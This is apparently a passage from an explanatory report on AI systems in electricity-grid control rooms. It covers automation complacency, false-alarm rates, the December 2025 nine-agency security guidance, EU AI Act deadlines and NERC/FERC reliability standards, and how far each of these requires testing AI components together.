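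Those instruments provide the independent information that approval depends on, but that doesn't help if people stop looking at them. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, found complacency and bias among experts as well as beginners. People monitored automation less well when other tasks competed for their attention, and practice alone did not solve this. Operators in a busy control room face such competing tasks during a disturbance.

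Warnings can direct attention to suspicious outputs, but false alarms outnumber real ones when errors are rare. Suppose the island's scheduler produces 288 schedules a day, and one in 1,000 is dangerous. A warning program flags 95 per cent of the dangerous schedules and 2 per cent of the good ones. The operator gets about six warnings a day, but only about one in 22 is real. After a week of false alarms, many operators would check the next warning less carefully. In their guidance, the nine agencies therefore ask owners to compare how often a system raises false alarms with how often real problems occur.

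The guidance also warns that people may lose the skills to run equipment by hand, which they need most when the AI fails. Regular practice without the AI would slow that loss, but operation would be less efficient on those days. To measure how well human approval works, a control room could plant known mistakes among the AI's recommendations and count how many the reviewers reject. The account of California's outage review doesn't include this figure.

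### The warning of December 2025

The nine agencies, from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, published their guidance on 3 December 2025. In a table of risks, CISA and ASD's ACSC list an "increased risk of cascading failure due to tighter coupling of actions" beside the point that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently.

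This is close to what Gazos and colleagues expected from microgrids with several layers of AI. The table shows that security agencies take the possibility seriously, but it gives no incident, measurement or detailed mechanism, so it adds little evidence about how likely such a cascade is.

The agencies advise owners to consider first whether an established technology would do the job. They also advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person involved, set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, and plan how to bypass or replace a failed model. The agencies conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, and they leave open whether methods for explaining AI outputs are adequate there. The guidance is voluntary, and the agencies acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly concern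 ordinary information technology.

### Binding rules

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on "high-risk" AI, which includes safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out that not every AI system in critical infrastructure counts as high-risk. The Act's recitals describe safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. The island's fault detectors would probably qualify, but its demand forecaster probably would not, even though a forecasting error could set off the detectors.

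The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, test their systems, keep technical documentation, and make event logging and human oversight possible. Some of these duties are directly relevant to cascades. The documentation must describe how a system interacts with other AI systems, and the system must be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from interaction with people or other systems. If a system keeps learning in use, its provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs. But the Act does not explicitly require testing several AI systems together, and a provider may never see the other models that an operator connects to its product.

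These duties don't apply yet. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and, according to the National Law Review, postponed them for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI safety components in products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery, Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives a new date of 2 August 2028. The European Commission still has to issue guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and on risk management, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

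NERC's standards become mandatory in the United States once FERC approves them. One of them, *CIP-010-5*, covers changes to important grid computers. For the most critical systems, owners must test relevant changes in an environment as similar as possible to the real one and document the differences. That would be a good basis for testing a chain of models, but the standard covers only changes that affect cyber security controls. Owners have to show only that those controls still work, so the island's new forecaster could pass with a loop gain of 1.1. FERC has approved 11 updated cyber security standards, according to T&D World's *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen Reliability of American Power Grid*, and CIP-010-5 is probably one of them.

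NERC's newest proposals concern AI as a consumer of electricity. POWER's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards for Data Center and Other Computational Loads* reports that in July 2026 FERC ordered NERC to submit standards for data centres and similar loads by the end of the year. The draft rules would apply to sites of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that in mid-October they still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators. The rules could address disconnections like those in Virginia, but they don't cover trained models in a control room.

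| Rule or guidance | Status in October 2026 | Testing of components together |
|---|---|---|
| Nine-agency guidance | Voluntary | Realistic tests, but no specific call to test AI components jointly |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Interactions documented; no explicit joint test |
| CIP-010-5 | Probably approved | Cyber security controls only |
| Data-centre standards | Proposed | Concern data centres as customers |
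| PRC-012-2 | Binding | Interactions between automatic protection schemes, without specific reference to AI |

NERC's *PRC-012-2* (2023) comes closest to requiring joint evaluation. It covers remedial action schemes, which FERC describes as detecting predetermined grid conditions and responding automatically, for instance by disconnecting generators or customers. At least once every five years, planners must check that each scheme avoids harmful interactions with other such schemes and with protection and control systems. A new or functionally modified scheme also needs a review before it enters service, according to FERC.

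A remedial action scheme that contained a trained model would presumably have to meet the same requirements. An ordinary forecaster or scheduler would not be subject to them, even if its errors could trigger such a scheme. It is unclear whether retraining a model would count as a functional modification. If it didn't, a model retrained monthly could go through 60 versions between evaluations.
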